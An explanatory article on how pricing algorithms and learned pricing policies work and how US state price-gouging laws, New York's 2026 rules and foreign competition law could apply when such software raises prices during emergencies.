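# Pricing algorithms in emergencies and price-gouging law

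## What is a learned pricing policy, and what is price gouging?

A pricing algorithm is software that sets or recommends prices. Airlines have used such software to manage their seats for decades, and since about 2010 it has spread to online marketplaces, rental housing, ride-hailing and, through electronic shelf labels, some ordinary shops. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice as "the use of programs to automate the setting of prices" and divides it into input data, pricing rules and the resulting prices. Price gouging means charging more for necessities in an emergency than the law, or a stated standard of fairness, allows. Pricing algorithms can raise questions of price gouging when a hurricane, wildfire or pandemic hits a market where software sets the prices.

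Some pricing algorithms follow rules that a person wrote. Others use a learned pricing policy, a mapping from market conditions to prices that someone fitted to data or the software found by trial and error. A seller can work out what a written rule will do when every rival runs out of stock by reading it, but usually has to run a learned policy to find out.

### Four kinds of pricing algorithm

The simplest kind of pricing algorithm is the repricer, which uses rules to set a seller's price based on rivals' prices. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, catalogued 185 repricing products from 130 firms. One of them, Prisync, lets a seller combine conditions, such as staying 5 euros above the cheapest competitor provided the price is at least 5 euros above cost. On Amazon, the rules often depend on whether the seller holds the "Buy Box", the panel that shows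 one seller's offer as the default. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, modelled an experimental dashboard on such tools. A seller writes one rule for when it holds the Buy Box and another for when it does not. Each rule can keep the current price, set a fixed price, change the price by a set amount, or match, undercut or exceed the rival's price. In e-commerce data, *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* found that firms cut their prices by 16.93% after adopting a repricer. It also found vendors selling "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow.

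A second approach estimates demand and then optimises the price. Suppose a shop estimates from its records that it sells q = a − bp cases of bottled water a day at price p, and each case costs it c. Daily profit is (p − c)(a − bp), which peaks at p = (a/b + c)/2. With a = 120, b = 20 and a cost of $1, the most profitable price is $3.50 and the shop sells 50 cases a day. Real systems use richer demand models and add limits on stock and time, but they keep the two steps separate. The fashion chain Zara's system for clearance markdowns is a well-known retail example.

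Bandit algorithms test prices while they sell. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, who must divide a fixed number of pulls between machines that have paid well and machines still untried. For a shop, each candidate price is like a machine. The shop might offer a phone charger at $9, $11 or $13 on different days, keep a running average of profit per visitor at each price, and mostly charge the price with the highest average while occasionally trying the others. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a single seller's problem this way, as online learning in which the actions are prices and the objective is profit. The usual measure of performance is regret, which is the profit the best fixed price would have earned minus the profit the shop earned. Testing costs money because the shop must charge some customers less profitable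 prices before the averages become reliable.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to maximise a reward summed over time. Its four basic terms are easiest to see in a shop that sells camping stoves and takes one delivery a week:

- The *state* is what the software has to go on each morning: stoves left, days until the delivery, yesterday's sales, rivals' prices.
- The *action* is the price it sets for the day.
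- The *reward* is the day's profit.
- The *policy* is the mapping from every possible state to a price.

The sum over time separates this problem from a bandit. A stove sold cheaply on Monday can't be sold on Friday, so Monday's price changes Friday's state. According to Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, a problem collapses to a bandit if no feature of the state both responds to the action and predicts the reward. In the stove shop, the stock level responds to the price and predicts the reward.

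Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r is each day's reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later days. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward from charging price a in state s and choosing the best prices afterwards. After each day, it moves that estimate towards the day's reward plus γ times the highest Q in the new state. The finished policy picks the price with the highest Q in each state.

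### A real system: Tmall, 2018

The best-documented field trial of reinforcement learning in retail pricing began in July 2018 on Tmall, Alibaba's marketplace for brands and retailers. *Dynamic Pricing on E-Commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial, which priced thousands of items over several months. The trial's engineering choices are still instructive.

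The software set one price per item per day using four groups of features: the item's price and discounts, its sales, its customer traffic, and how it compared with similar products. Each price had to fall between the item's lowest and highest prices over a past period. The team either divided this range into steps (100 worked best in its tests) or left it continuous. Rewarding the software for revenue worked poorly because swings in traffic swamped the effect of price, so the team rewarded revenue per unique visitor. For everyday goods, that measure was still too unstable, so the team rewarded the change in revenue per visitor instead.

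An untrained policy would have lost money while it experimented, and nobody had an accurate simulator of Tmall's customers. So the team pretrained each policy on logs of the prices that specialists and older rules had set and of what happened next. To evaluate a policy offline, they compared the price charged on each held-out day with the price the policy would have chosen, and counted the day's reward only if the two were close. This method is inexpensive and safe, but it can't evaluate a price that nobody had charged.

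The team write that showing different customers different prices at the same time is illegal, so they could not run an ordinary randomised test on live sales. Instead, they compared products priced by the learned policy with similar products priced by human managers. In a markdown season for 500 luxury items, the learned policy made a profit of 0.16 per visitor on a rescaled measure, while the managers' 2,000 comparison items lost 0.04. On one day the policy priced below cost and received a negative reward. Revenue and profit then rose for the rest of the season.

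For everyday goods, the year-on-year change in revenue per visitor was about five times that of the control group. This is a ratio of changes, so it does not mean that revenue was five times as high. The comparison also favored the software, because managers typically set prices at the start of the month and revisited only the items that performed poorly. Some of the gain may therefore come simply from repricing every day.

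### How common each kind is

Automated pricing is now common and still spreading, though reinforcement learning is a small part of it. Spann and colleagues cite a 2016 finding that about a third of Amazon sellers of best-selling products probably used algorithms, and another study which found that at least 34% of the rental units in its data were managed with rent-setting software by 2019. Sledge (2026), in *Supermarkets set to introduce 'dynamic pricing' as Bank of England warns*, reports that the Bank of England found around a third of firms planned to introduce market-responsive pricing tools within twelve months, up from roughly one in five a year earlier. *Who Uses AI for Pricing?* (Adams, Liu and Miller, 2026) uses US job advertisements as a proxy for adoption, because firms rarely disclose their methods, and finds that larger and more productive firms are more likely to adopt AI pricing.

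The evidence on the mix of methods is thinner. Hillenbrand and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that rule-based tools remain "vastly more prevalent" in e-commerce than complex AI or reinforcement learning. Their source is a 2022 paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, so the balance may have shifted somewhat since. Vendors' advertising gives a different impression. Of the products that Calzolari and Hanspach catalogued, 55% were marketed as using AI and 27% as self-learning, but these figures reflect vendors' claims about what is for sale and don't measure how many people use it.

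A survey of pricing managers by Spann and colleagues gives more direct evidence of actual use, though it had only 71 usable responses, all from people who chose to answer. Of these respondents, 67.6% worked for firms with pricing algorithms. As for methods, 29.7% named a simple rule (keep moving the price in the same direction while results improve, and reverse when they worsen), 13.5% named Q-learning, and 10.8% named "unsupervised or reinforcement learning". These percentages are consistent with a base of 37 respondents, so the last two would be only five and four respondents. About half of the firms with algorithms changed prices once a quarter or less often.

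Rawat looked for reinforcement learning that had demonstrably run in live operations of any kind and found few well-documented cases, almost all at a handful of very large technology platforms. The exception was a Chinese budget hotel chain, where reinforcement learning set only the average discount. A conventional optimiser divided the rooms among booking channels, because managers would not act on an allocation they could not explain.

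Sellers can now ask a large language model to configure their repricer, but the result is still a set of fixed rules. When Hillenbrand and colleagues let models do this in simulated markets, reasoning models chose rules that produced higher prices than human participants had.

### Shocks and unfamiliar conditions

A demand shock is a sudden, large change in how much buyers want at each price, such as a jump in a in the bottled-water formula above. A supply shock changes how much sellers can deliver, or at what cost. Disasters often bring both. Fessenden (2017) reports in *Price Gouging* that Hurricane Katrina in 2005 shut down more than 90% of the Gulf's crude oil production and that pump prices rose by an average of 40%. Motorists felt this supply shock far from the storm. Demand also jumps in disasters as people stock up on basics or look for transport out.

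A learned policy also faces distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in its training data and those it now faces. The Tmall policies trained on 30 or 90 days of logs before going live. A month of sales records would include a disaster only by chance, but the policy will still set a price on the first day of one. Bandit algorithms have a similar problem because their running averages reflect how customers behaved before the disaster changed their behavior.

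Evaluating a pricing policy offline, on past sales data, may not reveal problems before the policy is used. Rawat built a simulated shop in which past discounts shape what customers expect, and used a standard method to rank six discount policies from logged sales. When the logged discounts had been chosen at random, the method's ranking had essentially no correlation with the true one (−0.04). The best policy, never discounting, spent 75% of its time in conditions more extreme than 99% of that log. With a log of the same size from seven different past policies, the correlation rose to 0.70. The second log helped because it covered more varied market conditions, but any sales log is likely to contain few emergencies.

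### Gouging, fixing and surveillance pricing

Price gouging is not a technical term in economics, as Fessenden points out, and even the laws against it often don't quantify it. We can still distinguish it from two other complaints about pricing software.

Price fixing is coordination between two or more sellers, and it can happen without an emergency. In the early algorithmic cases, American and British authorities both acted against online poster sellers who had agreed on prices and used repricing software to carry out the agreement. Conventus Law reported that the UK's competition authority announced an investigation on 2 March 2026 into three hotel chains suspected of sharing sensitive information through a third party's tool. Learning algorithms can also settle on high prices without any communication, which *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* notes is legal in most jurisdictions.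 The same paper describes a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose in local duopolies once both stations had adopted pricing software, while prices in local monopolies did not change. A single seller can commit price gouging, for example the only petrol station on an evacuation route.

Surveillance pricing sets prices from personal data. PYMNTS's *Between Efficiency and Illegality* treats it as an input to algorithmic pricing, with profiles of individual consumers feeding the software that picks the price. CIRANO (2025), a Canadian research centre, describes a typical worry that algorithms identify customers who are unlikely to switch and quietly charge them more. The wrong in that case is treating two buyers differently, whereas a shop that triples the price of water for everyone during a flood has treated its customers identically and may still have gouged all of them. One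 piece of software could do all three things at once, but each requires different evidence to prove and has different remedies.

The problem specific to price gouging starts with the data that pricing software receives. As a hurricane approaches, a shop's page views jump, its stock runs down and its rivals sell out. These are everyday inputs, and they all push the most profitable price up. Calzolari and Hanspach found that 31% of repricing products track rivals' stock, for example to raise prices when competitors run out. The same hurricane may lead a governor to declare an emergency, which in many US states brings a price-gouging law into force, so a price increase that was legal in the morning can be illegal by the evening.

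The usual inputs do not reflect that change. When Spann and colleagues asked managers what went into their algorithms, the named options were costs, past revenue, rivals' prices, customer data and outside information such as economic trends or the weather. Neither those options nor Tmall's four groups of features included the legal status of a price. A reward based on profit or revenue also does not distinguish lawful sales from unlawful ones. Unless someone builds the law into the software, it can respond to a storm exactly as its owner intended and still set an illegal price, because the same event that makes a higher price profitable can also make it illegal.

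## When do price-gouging laws apply, and what do they limit?

The United States has no federal statute specifically on price gouging, so a seller's duties depend on the state. A majority of states have a law or regulation on the subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Gasoline Price Increases* (2026). Legal publisher FindLaw's *Price Gouging Laws by State* lists twelve states with no specific law, including Ohio, Arizona and Washington, although attorneys general there can sometimes use general consumer-protection law. The other states' laws differ so much that the same price, charged on the same day after the same storm, can be lawful in Alabama and a misdemeanor in West Virginia.

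### The trigger

In most states with a price-gouging law, the law has no effect until an official declares an emergency. California's Office of Emergency Services lists three ways this can happen there: a proclamation by the governor, by the President or by a local government. In Georgia only the governor's declaration counts. Alabama and Florida also require a declaration. West Virginia's statute, the West Virginia Legislature's *Protection of Consumers from Price Gouging and Unfair Pricing Practices*, refers to a declaration by the governor or the legislature. (The Congressional Research Service adds the President, who does not appear in the statute's definition.)

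West Virginia's officials can also impose price limits before an emergency occurs by declaring a "state of preparedness". The limits then cover only the goods listed in the proclamation. The same statute requires the Secretary of State to set up a register through which businesses can receive notice that the limits are in force, which is useful to those that must change the prices in their software. According to FindLaw's summary, Indiana's law on fuel prices also covers prices charged in the 24 hours before an emergency is declared.

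Maine and Michigan require no declared emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. Maine prohibits "unconscionable" prices for necessities, including fuel. FindLaw's summary adds that the law applies only during an abnormal disruption of the market, so it is probably not in force all year round. Michigan's consumer protection act applies in any conditions and bars a price grossly above what similar goods or services sell for. Massachusetts has no statute on price gouging, but its attorney general issued a regulation under the state's general law on unfair business practices. The regulation limits petroleum prices during "any market emergency", and FindLaw reports a further limit on the prices of necessary goods during a state or national emergency.

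Sources disagree about whether New York's law requires an emergency declaration. The Congressional Research Service lists New York among the states whose laws apply only after an explicit declaration. The current statute, which FindLaw reproduces, applies during an "abnormal disruption of the market", meaning an actual or imminently threatened change in the market that results from certain listed causes. These include bad weather, power failures, strikes, war, military action, national or local emergencies and drug shortages. The list ends with any other cause of disruption "which results in the declaration of a state of emergency by the governor".

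The disagreement is about which causes those closing words modify. A hurricane is enough to trigger the law if they modify only the catch-all, but the governor must first issue a declaration if they modify every cause on the list. The Congressional Research Service's quotation of the statute omits the catch-all, which makes the declaration look like a condition on every cause.

In the New York appeals court decision *Matter of People v Quality King Distribs., Inc*, Justice Higgitt (2022) wrote that the events listed in the state's law are alternatives and that a governor's declaration "is not a precondition". The court reasoned that waiting for the governor could let a period of gouging go unchecked. The state's attorney general had accused Quality King, a wholesaler, of gouging on Lysol disinfectant in early 2020. The attorney general dated the disruption from 31 January, when the federal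 health secretary declared a public health emergency. The lower court had used 7 March, the date of the governor's declaration. The appeals court chose 26 February, when federal health officials warned that they expected the virus to spread within the country.

The case concerned an earlier version of the statute, but the definition has since changed only by the addition of drug shortages. The court's reading is therefore the better guide to New York law. Under that reading, however, Quality King did not learn the legal start date of the disruption until August 2022, about two and a half years after the sales. A seller can program a response to an official declaration much more easily than to a date that a court will choose later.

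### Area and goods

Emergency declarations often cover only part of the area a seller serves. On 5 November 2026, Georgia's governor declared a flooding emergency in Fannin, Gilmer, Murray and Union counties while an earlier emergency over petroleum supplies was still in effect. According to the Georgia Consumer Protection Division's *Price Gouging Statute*, the flooding order covered water as well as fuel, and the petroleum order covered motor and diesel fuel. A shop in Gilmer County could not raise its price for bottled water by more than its costs had risen, but a shop outside the four counties could.

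For an online seller, where the goods are delivered may matter more than where the seller is located. West Virginia's statute covers sales to any person in the declared area. Missouri's rules, as summarized by FindLaw, cover necessities that the seller has reason to believe will reach consumers in a disaster area. New York's statute applies to every seller from manufacturer to shop if the product was in the state before the sale. *New York’s Failed Economic Case for Price-Gouging Enforcement* (2025), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that wants these laws repealed, describes a proposed New York rule that would extend enforcement to out-of-state sellers who offer goods online.

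California and West Virginia each list the categories of goods they protect, and both lists include food, medical and emergency supplies, building materials, housing and motor fuel. West Virginia's definition of emergency supplies includes generators. Both lists also include transportation, but West Virginia defines it as moving or storing property, so a passenger's ride-hailing fare appears to fall outside its cap. California has separate provisions for hotels and rental housing, where pricing software is common. Hotels there may still apply seasonal increases they had already scheduled.

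Georgia's governor must identify the protected goods in each declaration. Alabama's law used to cover commodities and rental facilities. The Alabama Legislature's *HB528* added services from 1 October 2025, which could include tree removal or taxi rides. New York protects whatever is "vital and necessary" for health, safety and welfare. In the Quality King case, the parties disputed whether disinfecting surfaces did much to stop the virus. The court thought it was enough that consumers in early 2020 had good reason to believe it did.

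### The baseline price and the limit

States measure price increases from different earlier prices. California uses the price that the same seller charged immediately before the emergency proclamation, or before an earlier date set in the proclamation. West Virginia uses the seller's price on the tenth day before the declaration. Alabama's *Determination of Unconscionable Price During a State of Emergency*, on Counsel Stack, uses the average price in the affected area over the previous 30 days, which may differ from any price the seller charged. Georgia's statute, also on Counsel Stack, uses the price immediately before the declaration and allows increases only for costs.

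Suppose a shop sells a generator for $1,000 ten days before a declaration, then raises the price as a storm approaches, reaching $1,200 the day before the declaration. Its average price over the 30 days before the declaration is $1,040. Other shops in the area have charged about the same, so the area's average is also $1,040. The day after the declaration, the shop sells the generator for $1,280, though its own costs haven't changed.

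| State | Baseline | Amount | Limit | Sale at $1,280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Seller's price immediately before | $1,200 | 10% above: $1,320 | Within the cap |
| Alabama | Area average over 30 days | $1,040 | Less than 25% above: under $1,300 | Below the test |
| West Virginia | Seller's price on the tenth day before | $1,000 | 10% above: $1,100 | Unlawful |
| Georgia | Seller's price immediately before | $1,200 | No increase: $1,200 | Unlawful if the governor listed generators |

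California and West Virginia both cap price increases at 10%, but their limits for this generator differ by $220 because they use different baseline prices. If a pricing algorithm raises prices in response to demand before the declaration, it also raises the legal limit in California and Georgia, but not in West Virginia. California's governor can undo this effect by setting an earlier baseline date in the proclamation. If that date were ten days back, California's limit would also be $1,100 and the sale would be illegal.

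Small provisions can also change the results. If the $1,000 was a temporary sale price, West Virginia lets the shop calculate the limit from its usual price. If the shop had never sold generators before, California would cap its price at 50% above what it paid for them. Reaching Alabama's 25% threshold creates prima facie evidence, which suffices unless the seller rebuts it. A price of exactly $1,300 would meet that threshold, and a price just below it is not guaranteed to be legal. FindLaw's table can mislead readers because it gives West Virginia's baseline as the price immediately before the declaration, which would put the limit at $1,320 and make the $1,280 sale look legal.

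The Florida and New York statutes set no numerical limit. Florida's test is whether there is a "gross disparity" between the emergency price and the average over the 30 days before the declaration. The generator's price is 23% above that average, and a court would have to decide whether that is a gross disparity. Massachusetts also uses gross disparity, measured against either the seller's own price just before the market emergency or the price readily available elsewhere in the area. Michigan's test compares the price only with what similar goods sell for, so if every shop nearby is also charging about $1,280, the shop has a good defense however fast its price rose.

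New York allows comparison with both the seller's own earlier prices and other prices in the area. In the Quality King case, the attorney general compared monthly median prices. The court preferred to compare each sale with the price the same customer had paid before 26 February, because Quality King, a wholesaler, normally charged different customers different prices. The drugstore chain CVS paid $62.40 for a case of twelve cans on 26 February and $95.96 on 1 April, 54% more. A local shop, Clinton Variety, paid at most $61.96 in February and $108.99 in April. The court treated these increases as prima facie gouging and sent the case back for a decision on Quality King's costs and the extent of the violations.

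Matching customers in this way works for a wholesaler with regular accounts but would be awkward for a website whose prices change every hour. For dynamically priced goods, a 2023 proposal in New York would have used the median price from the preceding week, according to Restaurant Dive.

Quality King also argued that terms such as "gross disparity" were too vague to be constitutional. The court accepted that the statute has no quantitative measure, but held that an economic regulation doesn't need one. It noted that businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act.

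### The cost defence

A seller whose costs have risen can usually charge more than the basic limit, but how much more depends on the state. Suppose a storm raises a shop's cost for a case of water from $4 to $5, and the shop normally adds 40%. Its price before the storm was $5.60, and California's basic cap is $6.16. If the shop can prove that the supplier's increase caused its own, it may charge up to 10% above the total of its new cost and customary markup, which is $7.00 plus 10%, or $7.70. West Virginia uses nearly the same formula. According to Georgia's Consumer Protection Division, that state allows the new cost plus the average percentage markup from the ten days before the declaration, so the shop could charge at most $7.00.

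Under New York's current statute, a seller can defend a price increase by showing that it preserved the seller's earlier profit margin or that costs outside the seller's control went up. Alabama excuses "reasonable costs". Florida is the most generous of these states, since it also excuses increases that come from national or international market trends. In West Virginia, fuel suppliers who can't determine their daily costs may charge distributors up to the previous day's average wholesale price at three named locations, as reported by a commercial price service. Software could apply that limit directly from a data feed.

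For most goods the calculation takes more judgment, because someone has to decide which costs to assign to which sale. After an ice storm in January 1998, a hardware store in Chazy, New York, sent a truck to Vermont for 54 generators. R Street recounts that the store sold 40 of them in advance at its ordinary markup and added the extraordinary costs of the trip to the price of the remaining 14. The attorney general's office thought the store should have averaged those costs over all the weekend's sales, and sued it for price gouging. Either method might have produced the same total revenue. A pricing algorithm that uses the cost of the latest delivery, or the replacement cost of the next one, also assigns costs to particular sales each time it sets a price.

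### Duration and penalties

California's limits last 30 days for most goods, which officials can extend, and 180 days for repair and clean-up work. In West Virginia, the general limits last for the whole emergency or 30 days, whichever is longer, and the governor must review every 15 days which goods they cover. Georgia's limits last as long as the emergency. New York's limits last as long as the market disruption, but the statute gives no method for determining when a disruption has ended. Pricing software therefore has to turn limits off as well as on, and the end dates for lumber and carpentry work may differ.

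Penalties range from fines to imprisonment. In California a violation is a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $10,000. The Los Angeles County District Attorney also lists civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation and mandatory refunds of the excess. West Virginia also allows a year in jail, but caps the criminal fine at $1,000. FindLaw gives maximum civil penalties of $5,000 per violation in Massachusetts, $10,000 in Maine and $25,000 in Michigan. Georgia can add up to $10,000 to its ordinary penalty of $2,000 or $5,000 when the violation is related to a disaster.

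New York's maximum penalty is now $25,000 per violation or three times the gross receipts from the goods, whichever is greater. The statute provides for civil penalties, injunctions and restitution, although the Congressional Research Service describes it as providing only for criminal liability.

An automated seller's potential penalty depends heavily on how officials count violations. The New York attorney general identified 432 Quality King transactions, which contained 46,020 cans. At $25,000 per violation, the maximum penalty would be $10.8 million if every transaction counted as a violation and more than $1.1 billion if every can did. A court can impose far less. But the appeals court held that a single gouging sale is enough for liability and that the state need not show a uniform practice, so a seller can be liable for one excessive price even if its average price across the catalogue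 is low. Alabama caps penalties at $1,000 per incident and $25,000 in any 24 hours.

### New York's rules of January 2026

On 28 January 2026 the New York attorney general finalised six rules that put numbers on some of the statute's terms. *Understanding New York's New Price-Gouging Rules*, a lawyer's summary (Ryan, 2026), reports that any price increase of more than 10% during an abnormal disruption is presumed to be a gross disparity. If an essential product did not exist before the disruption, such as a COVID-19 test kit, its price is compared with the earlier price of a similar product, and the same 10% threshold applies.

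Large sellers face a stricter presumption. If a seller has more than 30% of the relevant market for an essential product, any price increase during a disruption is presumed illegal. Under the statute, a court can find gouging either because the excess in price is extreme or because the seller used "unfair leverage". The 30% rule treats any increase by a powerful seller as a use of leverage, so the size of the increase doesn't matter. A repricer that adds a few cents to the price of batteries could put such a seller in breach.

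Both presumptions can be rebutted. A large seller can show that its profit per sale stayed the same or that it faced higher costs outside its control, and the rules count production, labor, storage and distribution expenses as legitimate costs. Ryan advises businesses to keep increases within 10% and to document price and cost changes as they happen. That is sensible advice for most sellers, but staying within 10% does not guarantee compliance, because a court can still find under the statute that a smaller increase involved unfair leverage. A seller with a third of the market has no allowance.

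The rules also leave the starting date uncertain. In the generator example, if New York's disruption began on the eve of the declaration, the increase from $1,200 to $1,280 is 6.7%, below the presumption. If it began ten days earlier, when forecasters first warned of the storm, the increase from $1,000 is 28%. Alongside the six final rules, the attorney general released a proposed rule that would give specific examples of when storms, extreme temperatures and similar conditions amount to an abnormal disruption. R Street had objected that the 2025 drafts let the attorney general's office keep the discretion to decide hard cases, so businesses would still be guessing. The examples would reduce the guessing about weather, if the office adopts them, but not about a war or an epidemic.

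### The gasoline price rise of 2026

The 2026 war with Iran tested these triggers with a shock that began abroad and reached every state. It disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's crude oil. The International Energy Agency called this the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market, as quoted by the Governor of California (2026). In Michigan, the average price of regular gasoline rose about 30%, from $2.99 a gallon before the conflict to $3.89 on 2 April, according to the State of Michigan's *Executive Order 2026-4* (2026).

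The Congressional Research Service wrote in May that the disruption had likely triggered some state laws, citing Maine's and Michigan's. It was less certain about states that need a governor's declaration. Even a law that is in force may still do little about a general rise in prices. Michigan's test compares a seller's price with other sellers' prices, so a station that charged $3.89 when the average was $3.89 was not grossly above the market, even though its price had jumped by 90 cents. Michigan's governor declared an energy emergency on 2 April, but the state's consumer protection act did not require one. In June the state Senate voted 20 to 15 for a bill against excessive pricing in declared emergencies, which then went to a House committee (MichiganVotes, *2026 Senate Bill 1042*, 2026).

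California had some of the most conspicuous gasoline prices but no general cap on them. Bloomberg Government's *California Warns on Price Gouging as Some Gas Stations Charge $8* (2026) reported a state average of $5.66 a gallon in March, which put an $8 station 41% above average. The state's petroleum watchdog, part of the California Energy Commission (2026), said that crude oil and futures prices did not support such prices and that it was contacting stations whose increases were out of proportion to their costs. It was acting under Senate Bill X1-2, a separate gasoline law that provides for market monitoring and investigation. The penal code's 10% cap on price increases requires an emergency proclamation. The Office of Emergency Services' list of the governor's protections, with end dates in June 2026, covered only repair and clean-up work after winter storms and a wildfire, and included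 no fuel emergency.

Whether New York's law applied depends on whether it requires a declaration by the governor. The statute covers war, military action and shortages of an energy source, so on the appeals court's reading it probably applied as soon as the conflict disrupted the fuel market, while on the Congressional Research Service's reading it would have applied only after a declaration. Even if the law applied, a fuel station that raised prices only enough to preserve its margin had a defence. In Florida, the exception for international market trends would have excused much of the price increase, with or without a declaration.

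Some governors declared emergencies over fuel prices or supply. The Northern Kentucky Tribune's *Governor Andy Beshear announces emergency measures to combat high prices* describes an order in which Beshear declared an emergency related to gas prices and sought a ten-cent cut in the gas tax from 11 May. He also activated Kentucky's price-gouging law. Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, declared an emergency over petroleum supply disruptions on 28 September, and the state's ban on price gouging was due to run until 30 November.

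By the day of the Georgia declaration, regular gasoline in the state averaged $4.19 a gallon and diesel $6.24, according to 95.5 WSB's *Gov. Kemp suspending state’s gas tax, declaring state of emergency* (2026). Georgia's baseline is the price immediately before the declaration, so a declaration in March would have set a different baseline. The law could stop stations from raising prices further unless their costs rose, but it could not reverse earlier increases.

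Bills in Congress would create a national rule. The Price Gouging Prevention Act of 2025 would prohibit "grossly excessive" prices and would presume a violation when a company uses an "exceptional market shock" as a pretext for an increase. The definition of a shock includes war and military action and doesn't require a governor's declaration. A company whose parent earned less than $100 million in the United States in the preceding year could defend itself by showing that costs outside its control directly caused the increase.

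### Countries that use competition law instead

Elsewhere, authorities often have to rely on competition law, which in the European Union, Britain and South Africa forbids dominant firms from charging unfair or excessive prices. These rules apply without an emergency declaration, but only to dominant firms, and a pharmacy or hardware store rarely has a large share of any market. Under South Africa's Competition Act, however, a firm with less than 35% of a market still counts as dominant if it has market power. In March 2020 the South African government added emergency regulations that made two factors relevant in judging whether a price was excessive: price increases without matching cost increases, and markups above the seller's average for the three months before 1 March.

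Two cases that year showed how broadly the approach could apply. In *Competition Commission v Dis-Chem Pharmacies*, the country's Competition Tribunal fined a pharmacy chain 1.2 million rand for its March prices for surgical masks, one of which had risen by 261%. The Tribunal inferred that the chain had market power because it could impose such increases during the pandemic without a matching rise in costs. In *Competition Commission v Babelegi*, the Tribunal found that a small supplier of workwear had charged excessive prices for masks in the weeks before the regulations existed, and the Competition Appeal Court upheld that finding. Under this reasoning, a small seller can become dominant, and so fall within the law, when its rivals run out of stock, even if it has changed nothing except its price.

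## Why would a pricing algorithm raise prices in a crisis?

A pricing algorithm may raise prices in a crisis because it has correctly estimated that a higher price earns more, or because its estimates are wrong in a market that looks nothing like its data. These causes need different remedies. Better learning methods reduce the errors, but they also bring the software closer to the most profitable price, which may be illegal in an emergency.

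### When the software reads the market correctly

Suppose a shop sells Q = a − p lanterns a day at price p. On ordinary days a is 100, and each lantern costs the shop $20. Daily profit is (p − 20)(100 − p), which is highest at a price of $60. At that price the shop sells 40 lanterns and makes $1,600.

A hurricane warning raises a to 160, so the shop could now sell 100 lanterns at $60. If it charges $61 instead, it loses one sale and the $40 margin on it, but it collects an extra dollar on each of the other 99, so profit rises by $59. On an ordinary day the same increase would have lowered profit by $1. Further increases keep raising profit until the price reaches $90.

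A shortage pushes the most profitable price even higher. If 70 people want a lantern at $90 but the shop has only 40, then 30 people leave with nothing. The shop makes the most money by charging $120, the price at which exactly 40 people still want one.

A crisis can also bring more buyers without making any of them willing to pay more. If 2.5 times as many people want lanterns but their budgets haven't changed, demand is 2.5 × (100 − p). The best price is still $60, unless stock runs short.

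| Situation | Best price | Lanterns sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | $60 | 40 | $1,600 |
| Buyers will pay more (a = 160), ample stock | $90 | 70 | $4,900 |
| Buyers will pay more, 40 in stock | $120 | 40 | $4,000 |
| 2.5 times as many buyers, ample stock | $60 | 100 | $4,000 |
| 2.5 times as many buyers, 40 in stock | $84 | 40 | $2,560 |

A rise in the shop's own costs has a weaker effect. If lanterns cost the shop $40 instead of $20 on an ordinary day, the best price goes from $60 to $70, so the shop passes on only half of the increase. Most cost defences in state law would cover that $10 rise, but not a rise from $60 to $90 or $120 while costs stayed the same.

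Software that maximises profit can find any of these prices from a good estimate of demand and a stock count.

### When it misreads the market

Now suppose whoever set up the software assumed demand is Q = 100 − bp and left only b, the sensitivity to price, for the software to estimate. On ordinary days this works well and gives b = 1. On the first day of the hurricane warning, the shop sells 100 lanterns at $60. The only value of b that fits 100 = 100 − 60b is zero, which means buyers ignore price. The model now predicts 100 sales at any price, so the software charges the highest price it is allowed to.

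If the ceiling is $150, the shop sells 10 lanterns and makes $1,300, instead of the $4,000 it would have made by leaving the price alone. Suppose the software then refits the model to the latest day's sales. It gets b = 0.6 and a best price of $93.33, which is close to the true optimum of $90 only by luck. The next refit returns the price to $150, and the price keeps alternating between the two while demand stays high. No value of b can make the model match true demand, because its demand curve starts at 100 and the true one starts at 160.

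A more flexible model would avoid this trap but could not tell from one day's sales what had happened. Three different demand curves all predict 100 sales at $60:

- Q = 160 − p, where buyers will pay more and the best price is $90.
- Q = 250 − 2.5p, where there are more buyers and the best price is $60.
- Q = 100 at every price, where the best price is the ceiling.

The shop has to try a second price to tell the three curves apart. At $70 it would sell 90 lanterns under the first curve, 75 under the second and 100 under the third.

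Old sales records can mislead the software in a similar way, even if every price in them was the right one. Suppose the shop has always charged $60 on ordinary days, selling 40 lanterns, and $90 during storms, selling 70. A straight line through those two points is Q = p − 20, so each extra dollar on the price appears to sell one more lantern. But the storm, which is missing from the data, raised both the price and the sales. Rawat simulated a retailer with this type of problem. Consumer sentiment, which the software could not observe, influenced when the retailer offered promotions and moved with the market conditions that drove purchases. The stronger the link between sentiment and promotions, the larger the bias in a naive estimate of how well a pricing policy would do. Recording the missing variable largely fixes the problem, so a shop that wants to learn from past storms should at least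 mark them in its data.

### Estimates beyond the data

Reinforcement learning can go wrong even without a badly chosen demand curve. Real shops have too many combinations of state and price for Q-learning to try them all, so the software fits a function, often a neural network, to the combinations in its records and uses it to estimate the rest. If the records contain prices from $50 to $70 and at most 200 page views a day, the network will still produce a profit estimate for a price of $140 on a day with 2,000 views, even though nothing in the records constrains that estimate.

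Choosing the price with the highest estimated profit makes the errors worse, because it favors prices whose profit the software has overestimated. Suppose that in one state, 20 candidate prices would each earn $1,000, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $200. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about $1,370. Training then uses that inflated figure as the value of reaching that state, which inflates the estimates for earlier states too. According to Rawat, standard algorithms trained only on a fixed log have performed worse than the mediocre policy that generated the log.

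This bias concerns profit, so the chosen price could be too low as easily as too high. But if the shop has always charged between $50 and $70 and the software is allowed to charge anything from $20 to $500, most of the untried prices are above the usual range.

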